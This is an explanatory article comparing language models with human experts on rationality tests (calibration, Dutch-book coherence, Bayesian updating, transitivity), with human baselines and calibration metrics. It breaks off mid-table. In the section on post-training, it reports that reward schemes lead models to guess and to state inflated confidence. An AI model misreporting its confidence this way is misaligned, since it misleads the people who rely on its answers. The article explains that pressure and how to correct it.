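# Forecasting When AI Exceeds Human Experts on Tests of Rationality

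## What do rationality tests measure, and what counts as exceeding a human expert?

A test of normative rationality checks whether an agent's beliefs and choices obey the rules of probability theory and decision theory. Psychologists have given such tests to people for more than half a century. In the 2020s researchers began giving them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can also state probabilities and make choices. The models' scores have risen quickly. Whether they already outperform the best human judges, and if not, when they will, depends on what a given test measures and what counts as outperforming a human.

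### Norms and descriptions

In *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making*, Baron (2012) describes a division that the psychology of judgment has used since the 1980s. A normative model is a standard for evaluating how well beliefs and choices fit together or fit the facts. A descriptive model is a theory of how people actually think, including their mistakes. A prescriptive model is a design for improvement, such as a retirement plan that defaults to a diversified portfolio. Baron's main demand is that the normative standard rest on mathematical or philosophical argument, not on observation of what people do. Researchers who assumed that people are rational and derived the standard from people's behaviour would conclude that people are rational and need no help.

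The distinction between descriptive and normative standards also applies to machines. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) recommends scoring human-likeness against answers collected from people, which is a descriptive standard. A model that made all the usual human errors would score well by that standard and badly on a normative test. A model can therefore become more rational by the normative standard while becoming less like a person.

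### Four families of test

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A typical question is "Which city has more inhabitants, Lyon or Leipzig, and how sure are you?" One answer reveals almost nothing about calibration, so the tester asks several hundred questions and checks, for example, whether about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence were right.

A test of logical consistency checks whether an agent's probabilities contradict each other. In Baron's example, a person gives X a 0.6 chance of winning a competition and Y a 0.7 chance. Only one can win, so the probabilities should not add up to more than 1, and the tester can mark the answer wrong before the competition takes place.

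Bayesian updating means revising a probability in proportion to how well each hypothesis predicted the evidence. The classic test item comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who in 1973 had people judge from a short description whether a man was an engineer or a lawyer. Suppose the man comes from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the description is three times as likely for an engineer as for a lawyer. The starting odds of 30 to 70 become 90 to 70, so the probability that he is an engineer is about 56%. With 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, the same description should yield odds of 210 to 30, or a probability of about 88%. Dunwoody (2009) recounts in *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making* that changing the group's make-up had only a minimal effect on people's answers.

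Transitivity requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The tester offers three jobs in pairs, ideally mixed in with other questions, and checks whether the test-taker picks A over B, B over C and C over A.

Calibration is the only one of these criteria that requires checking judgments against known facts about the world. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond called this kind of criterion correspondence, and he called agreement with logic and mathematics coherence. Dunwoody places transitivity, the probability rules and Bayesian updating under coherence. Bayesian updating is a slightly awkward fit, because the tester compares the answer with a figure calculated from the numbers in the problem, and not only with the agent's other answers. Still, the scoring doesn't depend on facts about any real engineer.

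An agent can pass a coherence test and still be wrong about everything. Baron, quoted by Dunwoody, gives the example of someone who assigns a probability of .90 to heads and .10 to tails. These probabilities sum to 1, as coherence requires, but they are wrong for a fair coin. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) describes a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, and who stays coherent whatever events one asks about. Similarly, a diner who ranks dishes by the number of letters in their names has perfectly transitive preferences.

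Forecasters can also do well on calibration without skill. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. Testers therefore usually add the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, coded 0 or 1. Lower scores are better. The 30% forecaster scores 0.21, while one who correctly predicted every wet and dry day with certainty would score 0.

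### Two ways to lose money for certain

A coherent agent can still be wrong about everything, but the traditional argument for coherence is that it protects an agent from combinations of bets that are certain to lose money. Suppose an agent uses its probability for an event as the price at which it will buy or sell a contract that pays 1 if the event happens. If it gives 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.5 to no rain, a bookmaker can sell it both contracts for a total of 1.10. Exactly one of them will pay out, so the agent loses 0.10 whatever the weather. If the two probabilities added up to 0.9 instead, the bookmaker could buy both contracts from the agent, and the agent would again lose 0.10.

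Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Each bet is fair according to the agent's own probabilities, but together they guarantee a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states that any set of prices that breaks the probability axioms allows a Dutch book. A converse theorem from 1955 shows that prices that obey the axioms do not allow one, given suitable limits on the bets. Both results matter because an agent would gain nothing by obeying the axioms if agents who obeyed them were equally exposed.

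Andrews and Sarkar report a real case in which a language model put the chance of a small fall in a stock at 0.4000, a small rise at 0.3833, and one or the other at 0.8167. The first two add up to only 0.7833. A trader who bought separate contracts on the fall and the rise at those prices, and sold a contract on one or the other, would keep 0.0334 per contract sold, whatever the stock did.

The money pump is the counterpart for preferences. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, illustrates it with an academic who holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank costs only a little salary, but prefers C to A, because the difference in pay is large. The academic therefore pays the dean $20 to swap A for C, another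 $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The academic now holds the original contract but has lost $60, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats this version. An academic who knew the whole schedule would stop at C, because the second swap leads to the third, which leaves the academic with contract A minus the fees. But a different order of offers brings the problem back. The dean first offers to end the matter at once, with A, for a fee. If the academic refuses, the dean offers B, and after another refusal C. The academic prefers C to A, so would accept C at the last step. Knowing this, the academic would accept B at the step before, because B is better than C. The first choice is therefore between B and A minus a small fee, and the academic prefers A minus the fee. So the academic pays, though refusing all three offers would have left them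 with A for free.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an incoherent agent is certain to lose money only if someone places and settles the bets. The agent can decline to bet, and if a bookmaker took the wrong side of every contract, the agent would be certain to gain. The loss is better understood as a measure, in money, of how much an agent's answers contradict each other, which researchers can compare across models.

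### What a representation theorem says

Both examples rely on a type of mathematical result called a representation theorem. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes the general form: behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some objective can account for it. That objective is a probability function, a utility function (which assigns each option a number for how good it is), or both.

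Transitivity is an example. Suppose we try to give options A, B and C numbers such that the agent always picks the option with the higher number. If it prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 work. If it instead prefers C to A, no numbers work, because A's would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. It is harder to prove the converse, that suitable numbers always exist when the axioms hold. For probabilities, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed in 1937 that a set of probabilities is free of Dutch books exactly when some proper probability distribution contains them all. Andrews also uses a theorem by Sydney Afriat about purchases within a budget, and one by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito that covers beliefs and preferences together.

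For a tester, the attraction of "if and only if" is completeness. A model that passes such a check cannot fail any further test of the same kind of rationality on the same answers, and the check needs neither an answer key nor a human judge. What the theorem leaves open is which numbers the agent has. Andrews warns that "coherence is not sufficient for good behavior": a fully coherent model has some probability function and some utility function, and both could be terrible. Nor do the choices pin the numbers down, since 100, 2 and 1 fit the example above as well as 3, 2 and 1. (Whether an agent that fits the description thereby has goals is a further question, and philosophers disagree about it.)

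The axioms are also open to dispute. Preferring known risks to unknown ones violates expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, but Andrews notes that some people would want that caution in a system facing real uncertainty. An answer scored as a failure may therefore reflect a different view of what is rational.

### Getting a probability or a preference out of a language model

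A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Developers train a base model only to do this, using a very large body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that follows instructions, usually through a combination of examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, some of it based on human ratings. The chatbots the public uses are post-trained models.

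The two main ways to get a probability from such a system are to ask for it in words ("give your answer and the probability that it is correct") and to calculate it from the token probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, for instance, the tester takes the model's probabilities for the letters A to D at the point where the answer should come and rescales them to add up to 1. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses both methods and also measures how often the model gives the same answer when the question is repeated and how strongly it hedges in ordinary language.

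These methods can disagree, and small details of procedure can change the results substantially. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took the answers of five open post-trained models on four question-answering datasets. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. The average token score was .149 after a bare question and .732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change alone reversed which method looked better calibrated. The effect was weaker in the base versions of the same models.

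Testers measure preferences in much the same way. They offer the model pairs of options or, as Andrews suggests, give it a budget and a list of prices, let it allocate the money, then change the prices and repeat. Andrews recommends assigning one fixed role for each batch of questions, because nobody expects a model to make the same choices when playing a cautious retiree as when playing a gambler. But if the model answers differently when the same choice is reworded, Andrews counts that as a violation.

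All of these measure responses. Andrews and Sarkar say that coherence in their sense may or may not correspond to anything the model believes.

### Three choices behind "exceed"

Whether an AI exceeds human performance depends on which humans it is compared with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI systems with people, proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same conditions as the AI. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark for skill at designing machine-learning experiments, sets a much higher bar. It recruited 24 researchers with relevant experience, paid each of them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, had at least two attempt every task, and kept only the best attempt. This is harder to beat than a single expert's result, since the best of several attempts is more likely to include a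 lucky one. The word "expert" therefore means little by itself, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, requires developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited and what qualified them.

Whether a model exceeds humans can depend on which humans it is compared with. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test on questions about real-world events. In its 2025 update, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, where lower is better. Models had by then overtaken the public, whose median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd on the leaderboard within a year. But GPT-4.5 was still well behind the 0.081 of superforecasters, people selected for their unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments. A commenter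 on the Effective Altruism Forum version of the update thought even this comparison unfair to the model, because it set a single model against the median of a crowd of superforecasters, and a crowd's median usually beats its individual members. The date of the human scores matters as well. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that ForecastBench keeps comparing newer models with superforecaster results from 2024. The point is fair, though Good Judgment has a stake in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

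Test results also depend on how the model is set up. A bare model answers at once, while a model in reasoning mode writes out intermediate steps first. It may also have tools such as a news search, or be one of many copies whose answers a program combines. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, built a system with all of these features. Several agents search the news independently, a supervisor agent looks up the points on which they disagree, and a statistical correction then pushes the final probability away from 0.5. They added the correction because language models tend to give probabilities too close to 0.5, often something like 0.6 when 0.85 would be right, which they think probably results from post-training. They also found single runs so unstable that averaging over many was essential. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) cites an estimate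 by the forecasting platform Metaculus that add-ons of this sort help as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. If that is about right, two people who agree on the facts could still give crossing dates most of a year apart, if one means bare models and the other means full systems.

The test set-up also affects coherence scores, sometimes drastically. Andrews and Sarkar normally asked the model GPT-OSS-120B each of 14 related questions in a separate session, as if they came from different users. When they asked all 14 in a single query, the incoherence almost vanished.

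The last choice is the statistical standard. Suppose a model's Brier score is 0.01 better than the experts', with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 worse to 0.03 better. Readers could conclude that the model is ahead, that the two are level, or that the test was too small to tell. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several models were "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters. This is a claim of parity, which is weaker than a claim of superiority. Parity in this sense is also easier to reach with less data, because a small test has wide confidence intervals. Differences in accuracy are especially hard to detect. Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, which make 105 possible pairs. Their coherence measure clearly separated 101 of those pairs, while the Brier score clearly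 separated only 32 on the same forecasts.

Coherence tests, unlike accuracy tests, also have a reachable best score of zero violations. A short computer program can get that score, and presumably so can a patient expert with a pencil, so a model can match such an expert but can't exceed one. The tester can make zero violations harder to reach by asking about more related events, since each one adds another chance for a contradiction. On accuracy tests, a perfect Brier score of 0 would require perfect knowledge of the future. Nobody knows how close to 0 anyone could come on a given set of questions, so it may be possible to beat the best human forecasters, by an unknown amount.

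## How well do human experts do on these tests?

### Calibration

The best-calibrated experts on record are weather forecasters. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) reviewed seventy years of research in *Calibration of Probabilities*. Their largest data set consisted of rain forecasts that the United States Weather Bureau collected nationwide between April 1967 and March 1968. The forecasts covered three periods. The stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of only 3 percentage points for the period right after the forecast and 5 points for the latest period.

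Forecasters had not always been this good. In 1951, eight professionals in Salt Lake City gave probabilities of rain that were too high across most of the scale. The reviewers suspected that the forecasters were hedging, since people complain more about getting wet than about carrying an umbrella unnecessarily. The meteorologist Allan Murphy credited the later improvement partly to forecasters' years of practice with probabilities. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) again judged American forecasters' probabilities reliable.

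Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) note in *How generalizable is good judgment* that experts predict better when they get regular, clear feedback and have many chances to learn. Weather forecasters, for example, give a probability of rain every day and soon learn whether it rained. The paper lists meteorologists, professional bridge players and racetrack bookmakers as well calibrated in their own fields, and parole officers, judges and investment managers among experts who predict poorly. It also cites Philip Tetlock's 2005 book on political judgment, in which 284 professional commentators and advisers forecast political and economic events and did worse than simple statistical extrapolation.

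Clinical psychologists are an example of experts with slow feedback. In a 1962 experiment that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, Stuart Oskamp asked 21 experienced clinical psychologists, 23 trainees and 28 psychology undergraduates to judge from 200 personality profiles whether each patient was in hospital for psychiatric or purely medical reasons, and to say how sure they were. All three groups were overconfident overall but underconfident on the easy profiles. The undergraduates were the most overconfident overall, with an average confidence of 78% but only 70% of answers right. After one group of undergraduates received feedback on their calibration, their confidence fell from 78% to 74%, while their accuracy stayed at 68%.

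Most other people in the review were overconfident too. Armed forces personnel at the Defense Intelligence School, staff at the Oregon Research Institute and British undergraduates were all badly overconfident on general-knowledge questions, to a similar degree. People did even worse when they had to give a range for an unknown number. In the studies reviewed, 20 to 50% of true values fell outside ranges that should have contained them 98% of the time, when only 2% should have.

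Physicians see the outcomes of many of their diagnoses, but their probabilities can be far off. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) gave 553 American primary care practitioners, about half of them doctors still in training, descriptions of typical patients and asked how likely a disease was before any test. For a woman with symptoms of pneumonia, the median answer was 80%, while the medical literature suggested 25 to 42%. For breast cancer in a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or special risk factors, the median was 5%, while the literature suggested 0.2 to 0.3%. Because the practitioners judged written cases rather than real patients, the survey doesn't give a calibration curve like the one for weather forecasters, but the format is unlikely to explain an error of more than tenfold.

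Superforecasters are the human group that researchers most often compare with language models. They come from forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community's research agency in the early 2010s. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for geopolitical events, and each year the Good Judgment Project put its most accurate 2% into elite teams. These superforecasters stayed accurate in later years, which suggests their results were not just luck. The tournaments ranked people by Brier score, which rewards more than calibration. Their scores also reflect teamwork, since superforecasters shared information and reviewed their mistakes together.

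### Consistency

The best-known failure of consistency is the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option can't be more probable, but 85% of respondents chose it.

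One objection is that people take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist". Collins, in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, addresses this by pointing to a version of the experiment in which each person saw only one of the two statements, in a list of five, and ranked the list by probability. "Feminist bank teller" got a mean rank of 3.3 and "bank teller" 4.4, where 1 is most probable. The misreading is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, although nobody in this version contradicted themselves, because nobody ranked both statements. Charness, Karni and Levin (2009), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, found that significantly fewer people committed the fallacy when they could earn a little money for the right answer.

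Experts rarely take such tests, but *Analysis of Physicians' Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome* (Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin, 2022) reports one given to 215 specialist physicians, who had held their medical degrees for an average of 27.5 years. Some of the obstetricians read about a baby in an awkward position during labor. They estimated the chance of a successful vaginal delivery, which required the baby to turn and then be delivered from the new position, and afterwards estimated the chance of each step. Pulmonologists answered similar questions about finding cancer with a biopsy.

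Overall, 78% of the physicians gave the whole sequence a probability at least as high as one of its steps. The figure was 75% for the first group of obstetricians and 87% for the pulmonologists. A second group of obstetricians estimated the two steps first, which should have made the multiplication easier, but 70% of them still made this error. Only one of the 215 physicians gave exactly the product of the two steps' probabilities. The scoring was strict about ties, which usually counted as errors, but lenient about estimates for the sequence that were only slightly lower than those for the steps. A physician who gave 70% to each step and 69% to both together would have passed, though the product is 49%.

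Most of these specialists failed a test on their own field, though a calculator could have helped them. The survey took two or three minutes, so it measures quick judgment. A physician with more time and a reason to be careful might do much better.

Mellers and colleagues tested superforecasters on a broader set of coherence tasks. Their first survey compared 173 superforecasters with 75 less accurate "regular" forecasters from the same tournaments and 92 undergraduates. In one task, the test-taker plays a physician choosing between two diagnostic tests for a patient who has one disease with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2. The more informative test tends to come back positive for the less likely disease. Of the superforecasters, 77% chose it, against 63% of regular forecasters and 54% of undergraduates. Choosing the wrong test makes little difference to treatment, since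 with the numbers given, the better test leads to the right treatment for 90% of patients and the other for 88%.

In a second task, participants could choose a scan whose result could not change the treatment. Among superforecasters, 71% declined it, compared with 63% of regular forecasters and 38% of undergraduates. The third task was to pick the two pieces of information that would best reveal which of two teams had sent a message. Two of the six possible pairs were useful, so random guessing would succeed a third of the time. Superforecasters succeeded 41% of the time, and the other groups did not do significantly better than chance.

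These tasks test whether people know what information is worth. Andrews and Sarkar test models by asking for a set of related probabilities and checking them for contradictions. None of the tasks does this, so the superforecasters' results don't provide a human baseline for a Dutch book test.

### Bayesian updating

The standard question for physicians goes back to a 1978 study by Ward Casscells and two colleagues. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000. A test for it comes back positive for 5% of healthy people. What is the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease?

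Of 1,000 people, one has the disease and, if the test detects every real case, tests positive. Of the 999 healthy people, 5%, or about 50, also test positive. So one of about 51 people with a positive result is ill, which is just under 2%. Odds give the same answer. A positive result is 20 times as likely for a sick person as for a healthy one, so it changes the odds of illness from 1:999 to 20:999.

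Casscells and colleagues asked 60 students and physicians at Harvard's teaching hospitals the question, and 11 got it right. The most common answer was 95%. In 2014 Arjun Manrai and colleagues asked 61 people at a Boston hospital the same question, and 14 answered correctly. The median answer among the 553 practitioners surveyed by Morgan and colleagues was also 95%, even though their question stated that the test caught every case.

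Morgan and colleagues also asked how likely a person with a negative result is to have the disease. If the test catches every case, the chance is zero, and no formula is necessary. The median answer was 5%. Many practitioners seem to have misread the test's 95% as the chance that any given result is right, a mistake that better arithmetic wouldn't fix.

How well people do depends heavily on how the question is worded. In 1995 Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage showed that people reason better with natural frequencies, which are counts of people instead of percentages. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency* uses the example of a mammogram that detects 90% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 9% of healthy women, in a group where 1% have cancer. In counts, 10 of 1,000 women have cancer and 9 of them test positive, as do about 89 of the other 990. The counts make it easier to see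 that only 9 of the 98 women who test positive, or about 9%, have cancer.

According to *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, clinicians solve Bayesian inference problems only about 10% of the time when the information is given as conditional probabilities. Giving it as natural frequencies raises the success rate, but *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* cites a meta-analysis in which 76% of participants, including medical professionals, still failed.

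Superforecasters do better on these tests than the other groups, but less well than their reputation might suggest. In their second survey, Mellers and colleagues gave five problems to 67 superforecasters, 90 regular forecasters and 186 undergraduates. The researchers accepted answers within one percentage point of the correct one.

| Problem | Correct answer | Superforecasters right | Regular forecasters right | Undergraduates right |
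| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cracked engine part | 47% | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Die and two urns | 29% | 34% | 13% | 5% |
| Mammogram | 7.8% | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Two cookie jars | 60% | 55% | 28% | 28% |
| HIV test | 20% | 78% | 49% | 44% |

On average, superforecasters solved about half of the problems, regular forecasters a quarter and undergraduates a fifth. The HIV problem, which gave every number as a count of people, was the easiest for all three groups. Superforecasters who got a problem wrong were generally about as far off as everyone else who got it wrong. Superforecasters did better because more of them knew Bayes' rule or thought to use it. A model that applies the rule reliably would easily beat them on these problems, but that would be weak evidence that it could match their forecasts of real events, because forecasters have to come up with the numbers themselves.

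A problem with a single right answer also doesn't show why someone got it wrong. A person can start from a bad probability, react too strongly or weakly to the evidence, or both. Morgan and colleagues separated these errors by dividing each practitioner's odds after a test by their odds before it, which gives the strength the practitioner implicitly assigned to the result. For a positive urine culture, the median strength was 9.0, exactly the value the literature supports. But the practitioners' median probability was 20% before the test, when the evidence suggested at most 1%, and 80% after it, when the evidence suggested at most 8.3%. For a positive exercise stress test, they multiplied the odds by 21, when the right multiplier was 2 to 2.7. After a negative mammogram, the median practitioner didn't lower the odds at all.

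The same people overreacted to one result, underreacted to another and responded about correctly to a third. In a 2019 review of decades of experiments, the economist Daniel Benjamin also found errors in both directions. Underreaction was more common, particularly when the evidence was strong, and people also gave too little weight to base rates. A single score for "human updating" would average these different errors together. It would be more useful to compare a model with people on the same evidence, and to score the starting probability and the revision separately.

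### Transitivity

In 1969 Amos Tversky set out to find people with cyclic preferences. He used a series of gambles, each offering a slightly smaller prize than the last but a slightly better chance of winning. The difference in odds between neighboring gambles was hard to see on the wheel that displayed it, so people tended to choose the bigger prize. When they compared the first and last gambles, the difference in odds was obvious, and some people then preferred the better odds, which made their choices cyclic. However, Tversky had screened 18 students and kept the eight who seemed most prone to this, so the experiment shows that cycles can happen but doesn't measure how common they are.

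Noise is also a problem. People often choose differently when they get the same pair twice, so an occasional cycle might only mean that they wavered. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober therefore proposed a different standard in 2011, which assumes that a person always has a proper ranking but that the ranking can change from one moment to the next. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* explains the resulting test, which adds the share of times a person picks A over B to the share for B over C, then subtracts the share for A over C. If the result is more than 1 for any three options, no mixture of rankings can explain the choices. With up to five options, passing this check for every three is enough to show that some mixture fits.

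Suppose someone picks A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and A over C only 40% of the time. These choices pass the test because 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.4 = 1, the highest value it allows, even though the majority choices form a cycle. The person could be ranking the options ABC 40% of the time, BCA 30% of the time and CAB 30% of the time. If the first two figures were 80%, the result would be 1.2, and the choices would fail.

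Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and concluded that much of the supposed evidence for cyclic preferences fits transitive preferences that vary. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* cites this work for the view that violations of transitivity are relatively scarce. But the result can depend on the standard used. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) objected to a brain-imaging study that had classified people with its own index of intransitivity, and reclassified them with two formal models of noisy but transitive choice. If someone compares the number of raw cycles in an AI model's answers with human results from the mixture test, they are holding the AI model to a stricter standard.

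The mixture test is also fairly easy to pass. In the brain-damage study, even people with damage to a frontal brain area involved in valuing options had unstable but transitive preferences. A person whose ranking changes every few minutes could pass, even if their choices now are a poor guide to what they will want tomorrow.

Budget choices are a more demanding test because they check many decisions against each other. In 2014, Syngjoo Choi and colleagues published results for 1,182 Dutch adults, who each made 25 decisions about dividing money between two accounts. Only one account would pay out, each with equal probability, and the exchange rate between them changed with each decision. Participants averaged 0.88 on an index where 1 means perfectly consistent. More consistent people tended to live in wealthier households, even after the researchers controlled for income and education. These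 results are a good baseline for the general population, but not for experts.

*Measurements of Rationality* found that people who score higher on tests of reflective thinking are more transitive in abstract choices, but not in choices with specific content. It is unknown whether the same holds for trained decision analysts or superforecasters.

### The missing experts

A different group of people does best on almost every test. Weather forecasters are the best calibrated when they forecast rain. Superforecasters, who have no special training in the subjects they forecast, do best on textbook Bayes problems. The best data on how experts handle the conjunction rule come from physicians, most of whom violated it.

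Doing well on one test is only a weak guide to doing well on another. Mellers and colleagues found that people's scores for coherence and two other aspects of judgment were positively correlated, but only at 0.08 to 0.39. A combined score separated superforecasters from the rest fairly well. In *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a one-hour test developed by a team led by Mark Himmelstein, sensitivity to base rates and skill at Bayesian reasoning predicted forecasting accuracy even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence. The top 20% of test-takers forecast about as accurately as superforecasters, and a third of the superforecasters scored at or below the 75th percentile. A former tournament participant writes in a Telling the Future review, also titled *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, that the test is better at spotting bad forecasters than outstanding ones.

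It is also unclear whether superforecasters are better than specialists. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* corrects a popular claim, repeated by Mellers and colleagues, that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts by about 30%. The forecasts that beat the analysts came from the Good Judgment Project's best method for combining many people's predictions. *Assessing near term accuracy* compared superforecasters with specialists on 38 questions about AI, climate change and other global risks that resolved by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well, and both were far ahead of educated members of the public.

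Models can be compared with a strong human panel on forecasting, but most human data on logical consistency and transitivity come from students and the general public. No large panel of experts has taken the consistency and transitivity tests that researchers now give to models, so a "superhuman" score usually means that the model beat people who weren't selected for their skill at such tasks. Testing a few dozen statisticians, actuaries or professional traders on the same items would cost little compared with a forecasting tournament, and it would show how much of the gap between people and models is due to people's lack of training.

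## Do models know how confident to be?

Researchers usually test a model's calibration on questions that already have answers, such as exam questions. They can score the results at once, whereas forecasts of future events may take months to resolve.

### Scoring confidence

The most common score is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, and in each bin compares the average confidence with the share of answers that were right. The ECE is the average of these gaps, with each bin weighted by its number of answers. Suppose a model has answered 100 questions:

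| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap (points) | Gap × share of all answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 10 | 2.0 |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 5 | 1.5 |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 | 7.5 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 11 percentage points, or 0.11. The ECE ignores the direction of the gaps. This model was underconfident at 55% confidence and overconfident at 75% and 95%. Its average confidence was 81% and its accuracy was 74%, so overall it was overconfident by only 7 points.

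The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With all 100 answers in a single bin, the gaps would partly cancel and the ECE would drop to 7 points. Some testers use a root-mean-square version, which squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root. This gives more weight to large gaps, and the result here is 11.8 points.

The Brier score needs no bins, but it measures more than calibration. It splits into three parts:

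Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error here is the weighted average of the squared gaps, which is 0.0140 for the model in the table. Resolution measures how well the stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy of 74%, which is 0.0039. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy and is 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.1924. The Brier score is therefore 0.0140 − 0.0039 + 0.1924 = 0.2025.

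Suppose a second model gives the same answers but assigns 74% confidence to every one. Its calibration error is zero, because 74% of its answers are right. Its resolution is also zero, because its confidence never varies. Its Brier score is 0.1924, slightly better than the first model's, even though its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to double-check.

*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) found a milder case of this among four AI forecasters. Grok 4.20 had the smallest calibration error, 0.003, but the worst Brier score, 0.165. Claude Opus 4.6 had a calibration error of 0.005 and the best Brier score, 0.131, because its resolution was almost twice Grok's.

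### What post-training does to confidence

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic published *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They mainly studied base models, and found that large models' token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. Calibration improved with model size, as did the ability to judge whether their own answers were true.

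A year later, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 tested the model before and after post-training, using part of MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The ECE of its token probabilities rose from 0.007 to 0.074. A likely reason is that post-training rewards a model for producing good answers, which doesn't require accurate probabilities. A base model learns to predict text, and it does this best if its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs.

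Rewarding only correct answers also encourages guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, note that the programming benchmark SWE-bench, like many others, gives a wrong answer and an admission of uncertainty the same score. Suppose a model's best answer has a 20% chance of being right. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, guessing averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, so the model does better by saying "I don't know" and scoring 0.

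This explains why models guess, but not why they say "95%" when they guess, since a reward for correctness alone is the same whatever confidence the model states. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) suggest that if people prefer confident answers, training on their ratings could teach models to report more confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Jixuan Leng and colleagues similarly found that the reward models developers use in place of human raters tended to favor high stated confidence, whether or not the answer was good.

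Developers can also include the stated confidence in the reward. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Mehul Damani and colleagues gave a model 1 point for a right answer and subtracted the squared error of its stated confidence. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model says 60%, it earns 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 points on average. If it says 100%, it earns only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. Saying 60% earns the highest average, so the best policy is to state the true probability.

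The point for a right answer is essential because without it, a model could give deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence without being penalized. Kalai and colleagues likewise observe that a model that is wrong every time can have zero calibration error.

Damani and colleagues found that ordinary training for correct answers made calibration worse, while their reward improved it without lowering accuracy, even on types of questions the model hadn't trained on. *ConfTuner* (2025), by Yibo Li and colleagues, trains models with a version of the Brier score instead. These experiments used small open models, so they show that training can improve calibration, but not how well calibrated the leading commercial models could become.

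### The trend since 2025

The most useful public record of calibration over this period comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions by specialists in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) had models state their confidence in each answer and calculated the root-mean-square calibration error. The table combines their results on the final question set, fixed in April 2025, with later ones from the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page.

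| Model | Scores as of | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Rough ceiling on average confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | April 2025 | 2.7% | 89 | 92% |
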